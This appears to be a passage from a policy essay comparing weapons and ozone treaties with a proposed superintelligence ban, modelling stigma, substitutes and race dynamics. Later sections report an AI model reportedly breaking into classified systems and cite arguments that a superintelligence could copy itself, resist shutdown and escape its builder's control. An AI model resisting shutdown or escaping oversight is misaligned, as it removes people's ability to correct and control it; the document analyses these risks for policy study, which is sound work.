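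The norm had appeared stronger before the war. In the twenty years after the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the only confirmed American use of cluster munitions was a 2009 missile strike in Yemen, and Textron, the last American manufacturer, announced in 2016 that it would stop making them. But the Pentagon, which had promised in 2008 to stop using the less reliable types by the end of 2018, dropped that deadline in 2017 because it had not found adequate replacements.

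### Members that left

Lithuania's parliament voted in July 2024 to leave the Convention on Cluster Munitions. The government gave notice that September, and the withdrawal took effect on March 6, 2025. Lithuania had never owned cluster munitions. Its leaders argued that Russia was using them freely, and that a country preparing to defend itself should not announce which weapons it would refuse to use.

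The mine ban withdrawals followed. In March 2025 the defense ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving, saying that the military threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly. Two weeks later Finland announced that it also planned to leave. According to UN News (2025), all five cited the change in their security since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

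Withdrawal takes effect six months after a state gives notice, unless it is then at war:

| State | Notice given | Left the mine ban |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania | June 2025 | December 2025 |
| Finland | July 2025 | January 2026 |
| Poland | August 2025 | February 2026 |

Finland and Poland have gone beyond keeping the option open and plan to manufacture millions of antipersonnel mines, according to Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (2026). Demokraatti's *Puolustusvoimat* (2026) reports that Finland's army wants to start with a million from domestic companies. The army has budgeted about €100 million, or €100 a mine, and hopes production will begin in 2028. About half a dozen Finnish companies could make them. Finland had destroyed roughly a million mines by 2015 to comply with the treaty.

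These states had accepted the norm, passed laws to carry it out and in several cases destroyed their stocks. They left when they came to believe they might have to stop a Russian invasion. Stigma can therefore weaken among a treaty's own members when the threat to them grows, because the threat raises *V* and the treaty does not raise *S*. Leaving together probably also reduced the disgrace for each state. Other members expressed regret but imposed no sanctions, and most European critics were allies who wanted the five countries well defended.

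Ukraine is already under attack, so it cannot leave under the treaty's terms. ABC News reports that Landmine Monitor's 2026 edition found Ukraine had been using antipersonnel mines while a member.

It is less certain whether the mines have more military value now than in 1996. Dense Russian minefields badly slowed Ukraine's counteroffensive in the summer of 2023, but they also contained anti-tank mines, whose value the ICRC study never disputed, and were covered by Russian guns. The study predicted that drones would replace minefields by giving early warning of an attack. Drones can also watch a minefield constantly, which meets one of the conditions that armies previously found hardest to satisfy. Finland's officers may have overestimated the weapon's value, as the ICRC believed officers did in the 1990s. That would not affect the inequality, because a government acts on the value it believes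 a weapon has.

Norway is the only NATO member bordering Russia that stayed in the treaty, and it criticized its neighbors' decision to leave. Commitment to the norm could explain its choice, since Norway hosted the negotiations in 1997, but so could a lower threat, since its border with Russia is short and far from its main cities.

### What the nuclear ban changed

Giving up nuclear weapons would cause a state to lose more military value than giving up landmines or cluster munitions, because no conventional weapon deters a nuclear attack as reliably. When the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons was adopted in July 2017, the United States, Britain and France declared that they did not intend ever to join. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has given up a warhead because of the treaty. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that about 9,600 warheads were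 in military stockpiles in January 2025, and that China had added about 100 in a year. All nine countries were modernizing their forces.

The ban's effects on allies have been small, and some have since faded. Sweden voted for the treaty's text in 2017 but decided in 2019 not to sign, after an official inquiry warned that signing would damage its defense cooperation with NATO countries. It joined NATO in 2024. Germany observed the first two meetings of the treaty's members but stayed away from the third, in March 2025, apparently because even observing had become awkward for a government that wanted more protection from American nuclear weapons.

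Supporters can point to changes in what governments say. In June 2022 the treaty's members condemned all nuclear threats. That November the leaders of the G20, which includes the United States, Russia and China, declared the use or threat of use of nuclear weapons "inadmissible". The treaty may have helped, but Russia's threats over Ukraine had also alarmed many governments that rejected a ban. In 2020 the United States urged members to withdraw from the treaty, which suggests it expected the treaty to have some effect, though American officials may have been worried mainly about their allies.

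South Africa is the only country to have built nuclear weapons and then dismantled them all. It did so around 1990, when Cuban troops were leaving Angola and the Cold War was ending. President F. W. de Klerk, who ordered the dismantling, later explained that the threat the weapons were built to counter had receded. No treaty then banned nuclear weapons outright. The South African government wanted to end its isolation, so foreign disapproval probably played a part, but it gave up the weapons when they had lost most of their value.

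### Public opinion on the nuclear ban

If stigma works through voters, the ban might succeed by persuading citizens before it persuades governments. In an experiment published in the *Journal of Politics* in 2022, Stephen Herzog, Jonathon Baron and Rebecca Davis Gibbons tested how firm American support for the treaty was. They surveyed 1,219 Americans and randomly varied what people read before giving an opinion. Some read objections like the US government's, such as that the treaty would harm national security. Others read about other people's views, and a control group read neither.

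About 65 percent of the control group supported the treaty. Support was lower in some of the groups shown a message, and because people were randomly assigned to groups, it is reasonable to attribute the difference to the messages. However, people in a survey see one argument at a time, while in a real political fight they would hear many from both sides. Few Americans had heard much about the treaty, so the 65 percent is better understood as sympathy for the idea than as a settled demand.

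The same three researchers ran a similar experiment with 1,333 people in Japan, published in 2020. About 75 percent supported the treaty and fewer than 18 percent opposed it, and the government's arguments did not easily change respondents' minds. Japan has still not joined. Its governments rely on American nuclear protection and have won elections without giving it up, so support from a large majority has not been enough where voters care more about other issues.

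In another survey experiment, in 2017, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans to imagine a war in which a ground invasion of Iran would kill 20,000 American soldiers. About 60 percent approved of a nuclear strike on an Iranian city instead, even when they read that it would kill two million civilians. The two studies questioned different people, so they cannot show that anyone holds both views, but they make it plausible that many Americans would support a ban in peacetime and drop their objection to the weapon in a war.

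### The supporters' reply

Supporters of the nuclear ban answer that it is too early to expect results. The treaty has been in force only since 2021, and earlier norms against weapons took much longer. Governments banned the use of chemical weapons in war in 1925, but the United States did not ratify that agreement until 1975, and a complete ban with inspections followed only in 1993. Supporters see the nuclear treaty's purpose for now as making the weapons less respectable, so that a future government can give them up more easily.

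Comparing the three treaties cannot easily refute this, because the more valuable weapons were banned more recently. The nuclear ban may have achieved the least because nuclear weapons are the most valuable of the three, or because it has had the least time.

In 2006, nine years after its adoption, the mine ban had about 150 members, including many former users and producers, and the trade in mines had nearly stopped. The nuclear treaty is now nine years old and has half as many members, none of which had warheads to give up, while several nuclear arsenals are growing. This is some evidence that military value explains the difference, though the nuclear norm might simply be starting more slowly.

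The withdrawals are also evidence against the idea that stigma only accumulates. The Baltic states had been members of the mine ban for roughly two decades, yet the norm had weakened there by 2025. Stigma may still grow over decades in peacetime, but it would have to grow enough to withstand the next serious threat. Even if it does, that would be of little help to a superintelligence ban, which does not have decades to work.

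### Were these weapons already losing value?

Campaigners may have succeeded against landmines because armies were ready to give them up. If so, landmines were already in decline before the treaty, and its success is weak evidence that stigma works. Political scientists call this a selection effect. The weapons that states agree to ban are not a random sample, so the bans may look more effective than they are.

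The American record partly supports this objection. The United States stopped exporting antipersonnel mines in 1992, four years before the first Ottawa meeting, and last used them on a large scale in the 1991 Gulf War. Its record on anti-tank mines is stronger evidence, because the treaty allows them. FCNL's *Understanding Landmines* (2020), which the Quaker lobby group has since updated, notes that the United States made no major use of anti-tank mines between the Gulf War and March 2026, when it reportedly scattered them over a village in Iran. For most of that time American forces were fighting insurgents who had few armored vehicles, so they would have had little reason to lay mines of either kind, with or without a treaty.

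Armies, however, still acted as if mines were valuable. The officers the ICRC consulted in 1994 unanimously wanted to keep them, and defense ministries resisted strict limits in 1995. Many of their governments joined the ban two or three years later. Campaigners may have changed those governments' minds by shaming them or by showing that mines were less useful than soldiers believed, but only shaming depends on stigma. If the governments were persuaded mainly by evidence that mines were not very useful, the method would fail against a weapon that really is useful.

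Four kinds of evidence could help separate a decline in value from an effect of the treaty.

| Evidence | Expected if the weapon was losing value anyway | Expected if the treaty restrained non-parties | American record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Restraint begins before the treaty | Restraint begins or deepens after it | Mixed: exports stopped in 1992, but Obama's limits came in 2014 |
| A similar weapon that the treaty allows | Armies stop using both | Armies stop using only the banned one | Little use of either kind of mine from 1991 to 2025 |
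| A war that makes the weapon more useful | Governments return to it | Governments hold back, or pay more for a substitute | Sent cluster munitions and then mines to Ukraine |
| Records of how officials decided | Officers say they do not need it | Officers want it, and leaders refuse because of its reputation | Planners won an exception for Korea; Obama gave up use elsewhere |

The fourth kind is the most direct, and Bower's history of American landmine policy comes closest to providing it. It makes a reasonable case that the treaty and its supporters pushed Obama to limit landmines more than he otherwise would have. But his limits applied where officers valued mines least, and the next president removed them.

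Biden approved cluster munitions for Ukraine 17 months after the Russian invasion and mines after 33 months, but these delays may not be a sign of stigma. His administration also hesitated for many months over tanks, long-range missiles and F-16 fighters, which no treaty bans, mainly because it worried that Russia would escalate the war. A better test would compare how long he waited to approve banned and unbanned weapons that carried a similar risk of escalation.

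None of the three treaties has produced a clear case of a non-party giving up a banned weapon that it badly wanted and had no good substitute for, while its rivals kept theirs. Such a case would be the best test of whether stigma restrains non-parties. The landmine ban probably had some effect on them, mainly on trade in mines and on American policy between 2014 and 2020. But each time the United States came to think it needed a banned weapon, it overrode the stigma within a few years, and the members that felt most threatened withdrew from the treaties.

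## Substitutes: why ozone-destroying chemicals could be given up

The United States sent cluster shells to Ukraine when ordinary shells, the main substitute, ran short. Substitutes also helped determine whether countries gave up the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, which absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Governments agreed to restrict these chemicals in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which every member of the United Nations has since joined. The treaty has halted 99 percent of the chemicals' world production, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018).

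### What the protocol restricted

The original treaty covered five chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and three halons, which were used mainly in fire protection. Richer members had to halve their production and consumption of the CFCs from 1986 levels by 1998 and freeze the halons, according to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997). In 1990 the members agreed to end CFC production by 2000, and in 1992 richer members moved their deadline up to the end of 1995, with a few exemptions for essential uses.

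CFCs were cheap, stable, non-toxic and non-flammable. Manufacturers used them to cool refrigerators, blow foam, propel aerosol sprays and clean circuit boards. In 1987 more than $128 billion of installed equipment in the United States relied on them, and the industries that used CFCs insisted they had no affordable alternative.

Their customers, however, wanted cold food and clean circuit boards, and did not care which chemical provided them. Some electronics companies replaced CFCs with water-based cleaners, and others changed their manufacturing so that the boards no longer needed cleaning. Refrigerator makers did need a new coolant, but it was such a small part of a refrigerator's cost that they could pay several times as much for it without raising prices much.

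### DuPont's change of position

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. The American company DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, called for more research before any regulation and promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat.

Aerosols were the easiest use of CFCs to give up. American consumers cut their purchases of sprays by more than half, and in 1978 the government banned CFCs in nonessential sprays. Most European governments did not follow. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) reports that DuPont and other American producers lost an estimated 20 percent of the world market as a result.

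By the late 1970s DuPont's scientists had identified several replacements for other uses, but all were too toxic or too expensive. The company stopped funding this research in the early 1980s, when official estimates of ozone loss had fallen and the Reagan administration showed little interest in new rules. As long as CFCs were legal, customers would not pay more for a substitute.

British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began calling for deep cuts, and people in the industry came to think strict American rules were inevitable. In September 1986 DuPont announced that it would support international limits. The next month it said that alternatives could be on the market in volume within five years, given suitable incentives.

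Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont acted largely out of commercial interest. CFCs had become barely profitable. The company expected the replacements to sell for five to ten times as much, and it expected few competitors to be able to make them. Only governments could create a market for such expensive chemicals. International rules would also bind DuPont's European competitors, which the American aerosol ban had not.

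In March 1988, DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, said the company did not intend to stop making CFCs. A scientific panel then found that the ozone layer was already thinning over the northern hemisphere, and three weeks after Heckert's statement DuPont announced that it would stop, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*. DuPont's executives said they had simply followed the science. The finding probably did change minds at the company, but executives also knew that it would bring tighter rules, and DuPont had been preparing to sell replacements since 1986.

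Governments adopted the protocol before the substitutes were ready. Six months later, company officials still thought that alternatives for key uses, mainly refrigeration, were at least five years away, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*. Regulation and research then reinforced each other, according to *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty* (2009), a pamphlet by Scott Barrett, an economist who studies treaties, for the British think tank Policy Exchange. Once companies had found an alternative to one chemical, governments could ban that chemical. This gave companies confidence that governments would also create a market for the next alternative.

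Some of the replacements were also harmful. HCFCs damage ozone, though less than CFCs do, and HFCs warm the climate. The protocol's members later agreed to restrict both.

### The United States was a member from the start

The Montreal Protocol started with a limited group that China and India joined later, but it is not a clear precedent for a treaty that begins without the major powers, because the United States helped to write it. American negotiators proposed cuts of 95 percent, the European Community, led by France, Italy and Britain, wanted only a freeze, and the two sides compromised on 50 percent. Ronald Reagan was the first head of state to endorse the treaty (Benedick 2005), and the Senate ratified it unanimously in 1988. The protocol is therefore good evidence of what substitutes and incentives can achieve, but it does not show that other states can restrain the United States from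 outside.

Reagan generally disliked regulation, and some of his officials opposed deep cuts. A study by his economic advisers helped settle the argument, according to the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024). The study found that doing nothing would cost the country far more than banning the main ozone-destroying chemical would cost industry. *Environment and Statecraft* (Barrett 2003) uses similar EPA estimates, which compare the Montreal Protocol with the United States making the same cuts alone. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein 2007) reprints these estimates.

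| Effect on the United States, in billions of 1985 dollars | United States acts alone | All parties carry out the protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 1,373 | 3,575 |
| Costs | 21 | 21 |
| Net benefits | 1,352 | 3,554 |

By these estimates, the benefits were about 65 times the costs if the United States acted alone and 170 times the costs if others acted too. The American government therefore had good reason to give up CFCs even if no other country did, and nobody needed to shame it into it.

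Giving up CFCs still required a treaty, because CFCs released anywhere damage the ozone layer everywhere. The EPA projected that without controls, about half of the ozone layer would be gone by 2100. It projected a loss of 49 percent if the United States acted alone, because other countries' emissions would keep growing, and 1.2 percent under the Montreal Protocol.

These estimates are very uncertain. They include more than five million skin cancer deaths by 2165, most of them among people not yet born, and depend on how much a government today should spend to prevent those deaths. The EPA also favored strict controls. But the costs of acting alone would exceed the benefits only if the benefits had been overestimated more than 65-fold. Sunstein adds that officials' perceptions of the costs and benefits were what mattered politically, and no systematic analysis in the late 1980s concluded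 that the treaty was a bad deal for the United States.

### How China and India joined

China and India used few CFCs per person, but their consumption was growing and could have undone much of what other countries achieved. They argued that countries with less than a quarter of the world's people had caused more than 90 percent of the problem. The 1987 text gave developing countries with low consumption an extra ten years to make the cuts, but neither China nor India joined on those terms.

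In London in June 1990, the members created a fund, paid for by richer countries, to cover the "agreed incremental costs" of compliance, meaning the extra expense of doing without the chemicals. It started with $160 million for three years and could grow by up to $80 million as more countries joined.

China joined in June 1991 and India in June 1992. Both kept the ten-year delay, which gave them until 2010 to phase out CFCs completely. They also wanted access to the replacement technology, which richer countries promised to make easier, though they refused to force companies to license their patents. Pfluger (2010), in *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, attributes the treaty's success to this bargain over money and technology.

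The members met again in the month China joined. They welcomed China's decision and raised the fund to $200 million, according to Hansard (1991), the record of the British Parliament. By July 2007 richer countries had paid in $2.27 billion, which is little compared with the benefits the EPA had estimated for the United States alone.

### Why joining became the better choice

The treaty's trade rules, in Article 4, also put countries that stayed outside at a disadvantage. The article's original text is on the website of UNEP, the UN's environment agency. Together with the fund, these rules changed a country's choice in several steps.

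1. From January 1990, members could not import the controlled chemicals from non-parties, so a producer outside the treaty lost its customers inside.
2. From 1993, any chemicals that a richer member exported to a non-party counted towards the exporter's own consumption limit. Members later agreed to ban these exports altogether. A non-party that relied on imported CFCs would then have to make its own or buy from other non-parties.
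3. Members were also to draw up a list of products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators, and stop importing them from non-parties. This threatened manufacturers who had never made CFCs themselves.
4. Members had to discourage exports of CFC technology to non-parties and give no new aid or credit for equipment to produce the chemicals. Technology for recycling them or developing alternatives was exempt.
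5. A poorer country that joined could get help from the fund with the cost of switching, and richer members could sell it both replacements and, during its grace period, a limited supply of CFCs.

Each new member made the first three rules more costly for the countries still outside, because they had fewer places left to trade. Suppose that being cut off from the whole world market would cost a country *T*, and that members make up a share *m* of that market. Giving up CFCs would cost the country *C*, of which the fund would pay *F*. Leaving aside the benefit of a healthier ozone layer, which the country would mostly get whether it joined or not, joining is the better choice when

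*m* × *T* > *C* − *F*

If *T* is 10 and *C* is 6 (both invented values), a country without help from the fund joins only once members make up more than 60 percent of the market. If the fund pays 4 of the 6, the threshold falls to 20 percent. Costs differ between countries, so those with the lowest costs join first, which raises *m* and can make joining worthwhile for the next group.

Barrett (1999), in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, compares this to a coordination game, in which each player wants to do what the others are doing. With most environmental treaties, by contrast, a country does best by staying out and letting others pay for the cuts.

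A threat to restrict trade works only if people believe it, and trade restrictions usually hurt the countries that impose them as well. Treaty members had their own reason to impose them, because they feared "leakage", in which the production they had given up would move to countries outside the treaty. The fund made the threat fairer, since poorer countries would lose nothing by joining.

Barrett notes in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008) that members never had to carry out the threat, and he takes this as a sign that the threat worked. The lack of enforcement also makes the threat's effect hard to measure, since a country that joined to keep its export markets looks much the same as one that joined for the money. Pfluger gives more weight to the money in the cases of China and India.

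In the formula, *m* is the members' share of the market, which matters much more than the number of members. The United States and the European Community were among the first members, so *m* was large from the beginning. If only countries with small markets had signed the protocol, the same trade rules would have cost non-parties very little. Any trade measures in a superintelligence ban without the United States or China would have the same weakness, unless the ban's members controlled something else the two countries needed.

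### A substitute for superintelligence

Superintelligence would be valuable because it could do things like find new medicines, design better batteries or run a business. If other kinds of AI could do most of these things, the world might lose little by giving up superintelligence, as it lost little by giving up CFCs.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, makes this case in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He thinks the danger comes from combining three properties in one system: high intelligence, generality to do many kinds of work, and autonomy to act without supervision. He calls systems with only one or two of these "Tool AI" and thinks they would be easier to control. AlphaFold, for example, predicts the shapes of proteins far better than any person can, but it cannot do unrelated work or pursue plans of its own. Aguirre argues that such tools could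 deliver most of the benefits people want from AI, and he proposes limits on computing power to keep developers from going beyond them.

The history of CFCs offers some support for his argument. The replacements were also unfinished when governments decided to rely on them, and companies invested in them because regulation meant there would be a market. A ban on superintelligence might likewise push money and researchers towards narrower systems. Frontier AI companies would be well placed to build these, as DuPont was to make new coolants.

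There is much less evidence, though, that narrower AI could deliver most of the benefits. Engineers could test a new coolant against the old one in a refrigerator, but nobody can compare narrower AI with superintelligence, which does not exist yet. Some of the expected benefits may also depend on the combination Aguirre wants to avoid. A system that could plan a research program, run the experiments and change direction when they failed would need considerable generality and autonomy, and a collection of narrow tools might still leave most of that work to people. Companies are already building general systems that can act with little supervision and would have to give them up, whereas DuPont gave up a product that had stopped making much money.

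Narrower systems can also be dangerous, as some CFC replacements were. An AI that is very good at designing proteins might help someone design a toxin, even if it has no aims of its own.

### Economic and strategic substitutes

Even if Aguirre is right about the benefits, governments may still want superintelligence to keep up with their rivals. Narrower AI might be a good economic substitute, providing the same goods and services, such as medicines or cheap energy, at a similar cost. But it might be a poor strategic substitute, leaving a state weaker against its rivals than superintelligence would.

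Military and political power are relative, whereas a family's refrigerator keeps food just as cold when the neighbors buy a better one. If China built a superintelligence it could control, the United States might be unable to protect its computer networks or match Chinese weapons, even if it had excellent medical AI. A government that wants to be ahead therefore gains little from a system designed to be weaker. In the inequality, narrower AI would raise the value of the best substitute for the economic benefits, but the forgone value would still include the strategic advantage.

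Aguirre answers that nobody would control a superintelligence, so building one first would bring no advantage. If so, narrower AI that a state can control would also be the better strategic choice. But this persuades only leaders who accept that the control problem will remain unsolved. A leader who thinks their own scientists could solve it, or that a rival's might, still has a reason to race.

The value of being ahead also depends on what the rival does. If the United States and China both gave up superintelligence, and each could check that the other had, neither would fall behind by using narrower systems. CFC producers faced a commercial version of this problem. American companies lost ground to European ones when only the United States restricted aerosols. The protocol could put both under the same limits because the main competitors joined. A superintelligence ban without the United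 States and China would leave each with reason to fear that the other was still pursuing it.

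## What the United States and China would give up by not building superintelligence

The United States could give up CFCs with little loss because replacements did the same job. The loss from giving up superintelligence is harder to estimate, partly because public debate tends not to distinguish between the AI people already use, better AI that still falls short of superintelligence, and superintelligence itself. A ban would rule out superintelligence. How much of the better AI it also ruled out would depend on where the treaty set its limit.

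### What AI is worth today

American spending on data centers and the computers inside them runs at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 percent of GDP, according to the economist Furman (2026) in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*. Using the Federal Reserve's model of the economy, Furman found that the construction had raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent. Most of the equipment is imported, and imports do not add to GDP. Including the rise in the stock market brings the effect to 0.6 percent. Furman sees some signs that AI is making workers more productive but calls them "debatable and not large". In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) similarly found that adoption was growing fast but that effects on productivity and jobs were still small.

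In the same model, the end of the boom and the loss of the AI stock gains would cut growth by about half a percentage point in the first year and a quarter point in the second. Furman stresses that this is one model. If it is roughly right, the US economy could withstand the end of the boom.

Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each in November 2026 and ended its first day of trading worth about $1.75 trillion (ABC News, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). The company was unprofitable under standard accounting rules and had signed deals to spend $900 billion on computing power and infrastructure (Ortutay, *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation*, 2026). Its shareholders must expect far larger profits, but these could come from better versions of the products it already sells, so we cannot tell from the share price how much of the company's value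 depends on superintelligence.

### Military and intelligence uses

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. In the first 24 hours, American commanders used Anthropic's model Claude, inside the Maven Smart System targeting platform, to choose and rank about 1,000 targets. That was more than twice the pace at the start of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, according to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026). The campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days.

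It did not win the war. By July the American commander had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted, and in late November Iran was still attacking American forces and oil tankers. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, said in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. On the first day, a strike on a girls' school in Minab killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Press reports blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI.

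AI targeting may be less valuable than the number of strikes suggests if it is judged, as landmines were earlier, by how much worse an army would do without it. The Pentagon nevertheless treats AI as very valuable. Since January 2026, its strategy has required the armed forces to adopt frontier models within 30 days of their release, and in May the Pentagon raised the number of AI suppliers cleared for its most secret networks from one to eight.

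The case for AI in espionage is stronger. Miotti writes that the head of the National Security Agency, General Joshua Rudd, confirmed that Anthropic's Mythos model had broken into almost all of "our classified systems" within hours. Any intelligence service would want a tool that could do that to a rival, and would need one to find its own weaknesses before a rival did.

China's leaders want the same things. In July 2026 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that the armed forces should gradually build an "intelligent military system", according to Varma (2026), in *Enhance use of AI to develop intelligent military*. *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026) reports that two US House committees cited procurement records in which the Chinese military sought servers to run the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen. The committees were arguing for restrictions on Chinese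 models, so they had reason to stress the threat. Chinese military researchers have also used OpenAI and Anthropic models to train defense systems, according to Baptista (2026), in *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*.

A ban on superintelligence would not affect any of these uses. It would matter more to governments that expect the next models to be much better, as the Pentagon's 30-day rule implies it does. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, more than half gave at least even odds that technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites this survey along with the skeptics' reply that new ideas still have to go through procurement and production. AI somewhat short of superintelligence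 might bring much of that acceleration, or very little. Governments therefore have to guess what superintelligence would add, and their guesses range from control of the world to extinction.

### The argument that no state gains

Miotti holds that it is in no country's interest for anyone, including that country, to build superintelligence. Des Browne, a former British defense secretary, makes the same case in *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, a 2026 commentary for the London defense think tank RUSI. Browne writes that a nuclear weapon cannot improve itself, copy itself or resist being switched off. A superintelligence could do all three, so a state that built one would give up control of it.

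Browne also recalls that before the first nuclear test in 1945, some physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They calculated that this was extremely unlikely and went ahead. Browne says that AI scientists have done no such reassuring calculation and know of no way to control a system more intelligent than people.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend the strongest version in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In an online supplement, *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, they answer the objection that some country would cheat. North Korea broke international law to get nuclear weapons but has never used them, because its leaders know they would not survive a nuclear war. Yudkowsky and Soares expect any leader who understood superintelligence to behave the same way. *V* in the inequality would then be far below zero.

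Yudkowsky and Soares also concede that a government might see a 95 percent chance of gaining wealth and power from superintelligence and a 5 percent chance of it killing everyone, and be reckless enough to accept those odds. They think the risk is much higher, but many experts would not be surprised by those odds. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reports that forecasts of human extinction from AI often have a median of around 5 percent. In the surveys it cites, between 38 and 51 percent of researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes that bad. The conclusion that no state gains therefore depends on a high estimate of the risk, and governments with lower estimates have no reason to accept it.

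### The argument for getting there first

Those who want the United States to race usually argue that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that because no state can tolerate a rival having that advantage, the United States must build it first. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has predicted "complete dominance" for those who have superintelligence. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project.

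*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the first step requires a sudden leap in military power, because otherwise rivals would see it coming and either catch up or intervene. The leap would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, since a state that could still destroy American cities would not be at America's mercy, even if it were weaker in every other way.

Both conditions are doubtful. Superintelligence might find an enemy's submarines and mobile launchers or build a missile defense that stops every missile. But James Fearon, a political scientist cited by Rendall and his co-authors, thinks even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome countermeasures to these efforts. Others think spies would soon erase any lead, and secrets from the Manhattan Project did leak to the Soviet Union.

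Katzke and Futerman grant the first step but argue that it makes racing a bad idea. If superintelligence would disarm China, China has reason to attack the project before it is finished. The United States could avoid this only if China did not understand the stakes, if the United States could hide the project, or if China thought it might win. If China did not understand the stakes, there would be no race. The United States probably could not hide the project, because it would need enormous data centers. China would think it might win only if the race were so close that neither side could spare time for safety.

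A rival could stop a superintelligence project without going to war. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes that states deter each other by threatening to sabotage any bid for dominance, for example with cyberattacks. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats such deterrence as a promising alternative to a race, but argues that it would probably slow AI progress rather than stop it for good, and could lead to military escalation.

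Katzke and Futerman add that whoever controlled a superintelligence that could defeat foreign armies could probably also overthrow their own government. Most Americans would see this as a drawback, but a ruler might see it as a benefit, so the value of superintelligence to a country can differ from its value to the country's rulers.

Racing could still be rational. In one of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States is about to build superintelligence and thinks there is a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. It also thinks there is a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States holds back, and it considers Chinese dominance as bad as human extinction. A government that cares above all about its own survival will build superintelligence, because 10 percent is the smaller risk. It would hold back only if it thought China's chance of building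 superintelligence was below 10 percent.

### Adding catastrophe to the inequality

The earlier inequality treated *V* as a single number. For superintelligence it helps to split it. Let *V* now be the value of a superintelligence that its builder controls, *p* the probability of catastrophe as the government sees it, and *D* the damage a catastrophe would do. *A* is still the value of the best substitute and *S* the cost of stigma. The non-party abstains when

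*S* > (1 − *p*)*V* − *pD* − *A*

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a similar expression for the payoff of the first player to deploy a very powerful AI. It also subtracts the cost of the investment and lets a second player keep some of the market.

This example uses the high-value technology from the earlier table, with *V* at 100, *A* at 30 and *S* at 5, and assumes that a catastrophe would cause a loss of 400. All these numbers are invented.

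| Perceived chance of catastrophe | Expected value of building | Forgone value after the substitute | Result when *S* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 70 | Goes ahead |
| 5% | 75 | 45 | Goes ahead |
| 10% | 50 | 20 | Goes ahead |
| 13% | 35 | 5 | Indifferent |
| 15% | 25 | −5 | Abstains |
| 20% | 0 | −30 | Abstains |

The choice flips at 13 percent. Without stigma it would flip at 14 percent, so all the stigma the treaty's members can produce lowers the threshold by one percentage point. Ten times as much stigma, which made no difference in the earlier table, would lower it to 4 percent.

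The threshold also depends heavily on *D*. A government that put the damage at 2,000 would stop at a risk of about 3 percent. One that cared little about people outside its borders, or about anything after its own time in office, might put *D* low and accept a much greater risk. The formula also leaves out the rival. If China will build superintelligence anyway, American restraint does not remove the danger, and the United States may think it would at least run its own project more carefully than China would.

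### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

Two simple models from game theory account for the rival's choice, and they lead to different advice. In a prisoner's dilemma, each country does better by building superintelligence regardless of what the other does, even though both would be better off if neither built it. In a trust dilemma, each country wants to abstain if the other abstains and to build if the other builds.

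The table gives the payoff to one state, and its rival faces the same choice. The trust dilemma uses Katzke and Futerman's illustrative numbers, and the prisoner's dilemma changes only one of them, from 2 to 12.

| The state's choice | Rival abstains | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Abstain | 10 | 0 |
| Build, in a trust dilemma | 2 | 1 |
| Build, in a prisoner's dilemma | 12 | 1 |

In both games, a state should build if its rival does, because building is then worth 1 and abstaining is worth 0. The games differ when the rival abstains. In the prisoner's dilemma, winning alone is worth 12 and mutual restraint is worth 10, so a state gains by breaking a promise to abstain. In the trust dilemma, winning alone is worth only 2, because the winner may lose control of the superintelligence or provoke a war. Neither side then has a reason to cheat unless it expects the other to.

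If a state thinks the chance that its rival abstains is *c*, abstaining is worth 10*c* on average and building is worth 2*c* + (1 − *c*). Abstaining is better once *c* passes one ninth, or about 11 percent. That supports Katzke and Futerman's view that inspections could be far from perfect and still work. But the threshold is low because they assign a large reward to mutual restraint. If that reward were 3 instead of 10, each side would need to be more than 50 percent confident that the other would abstain.

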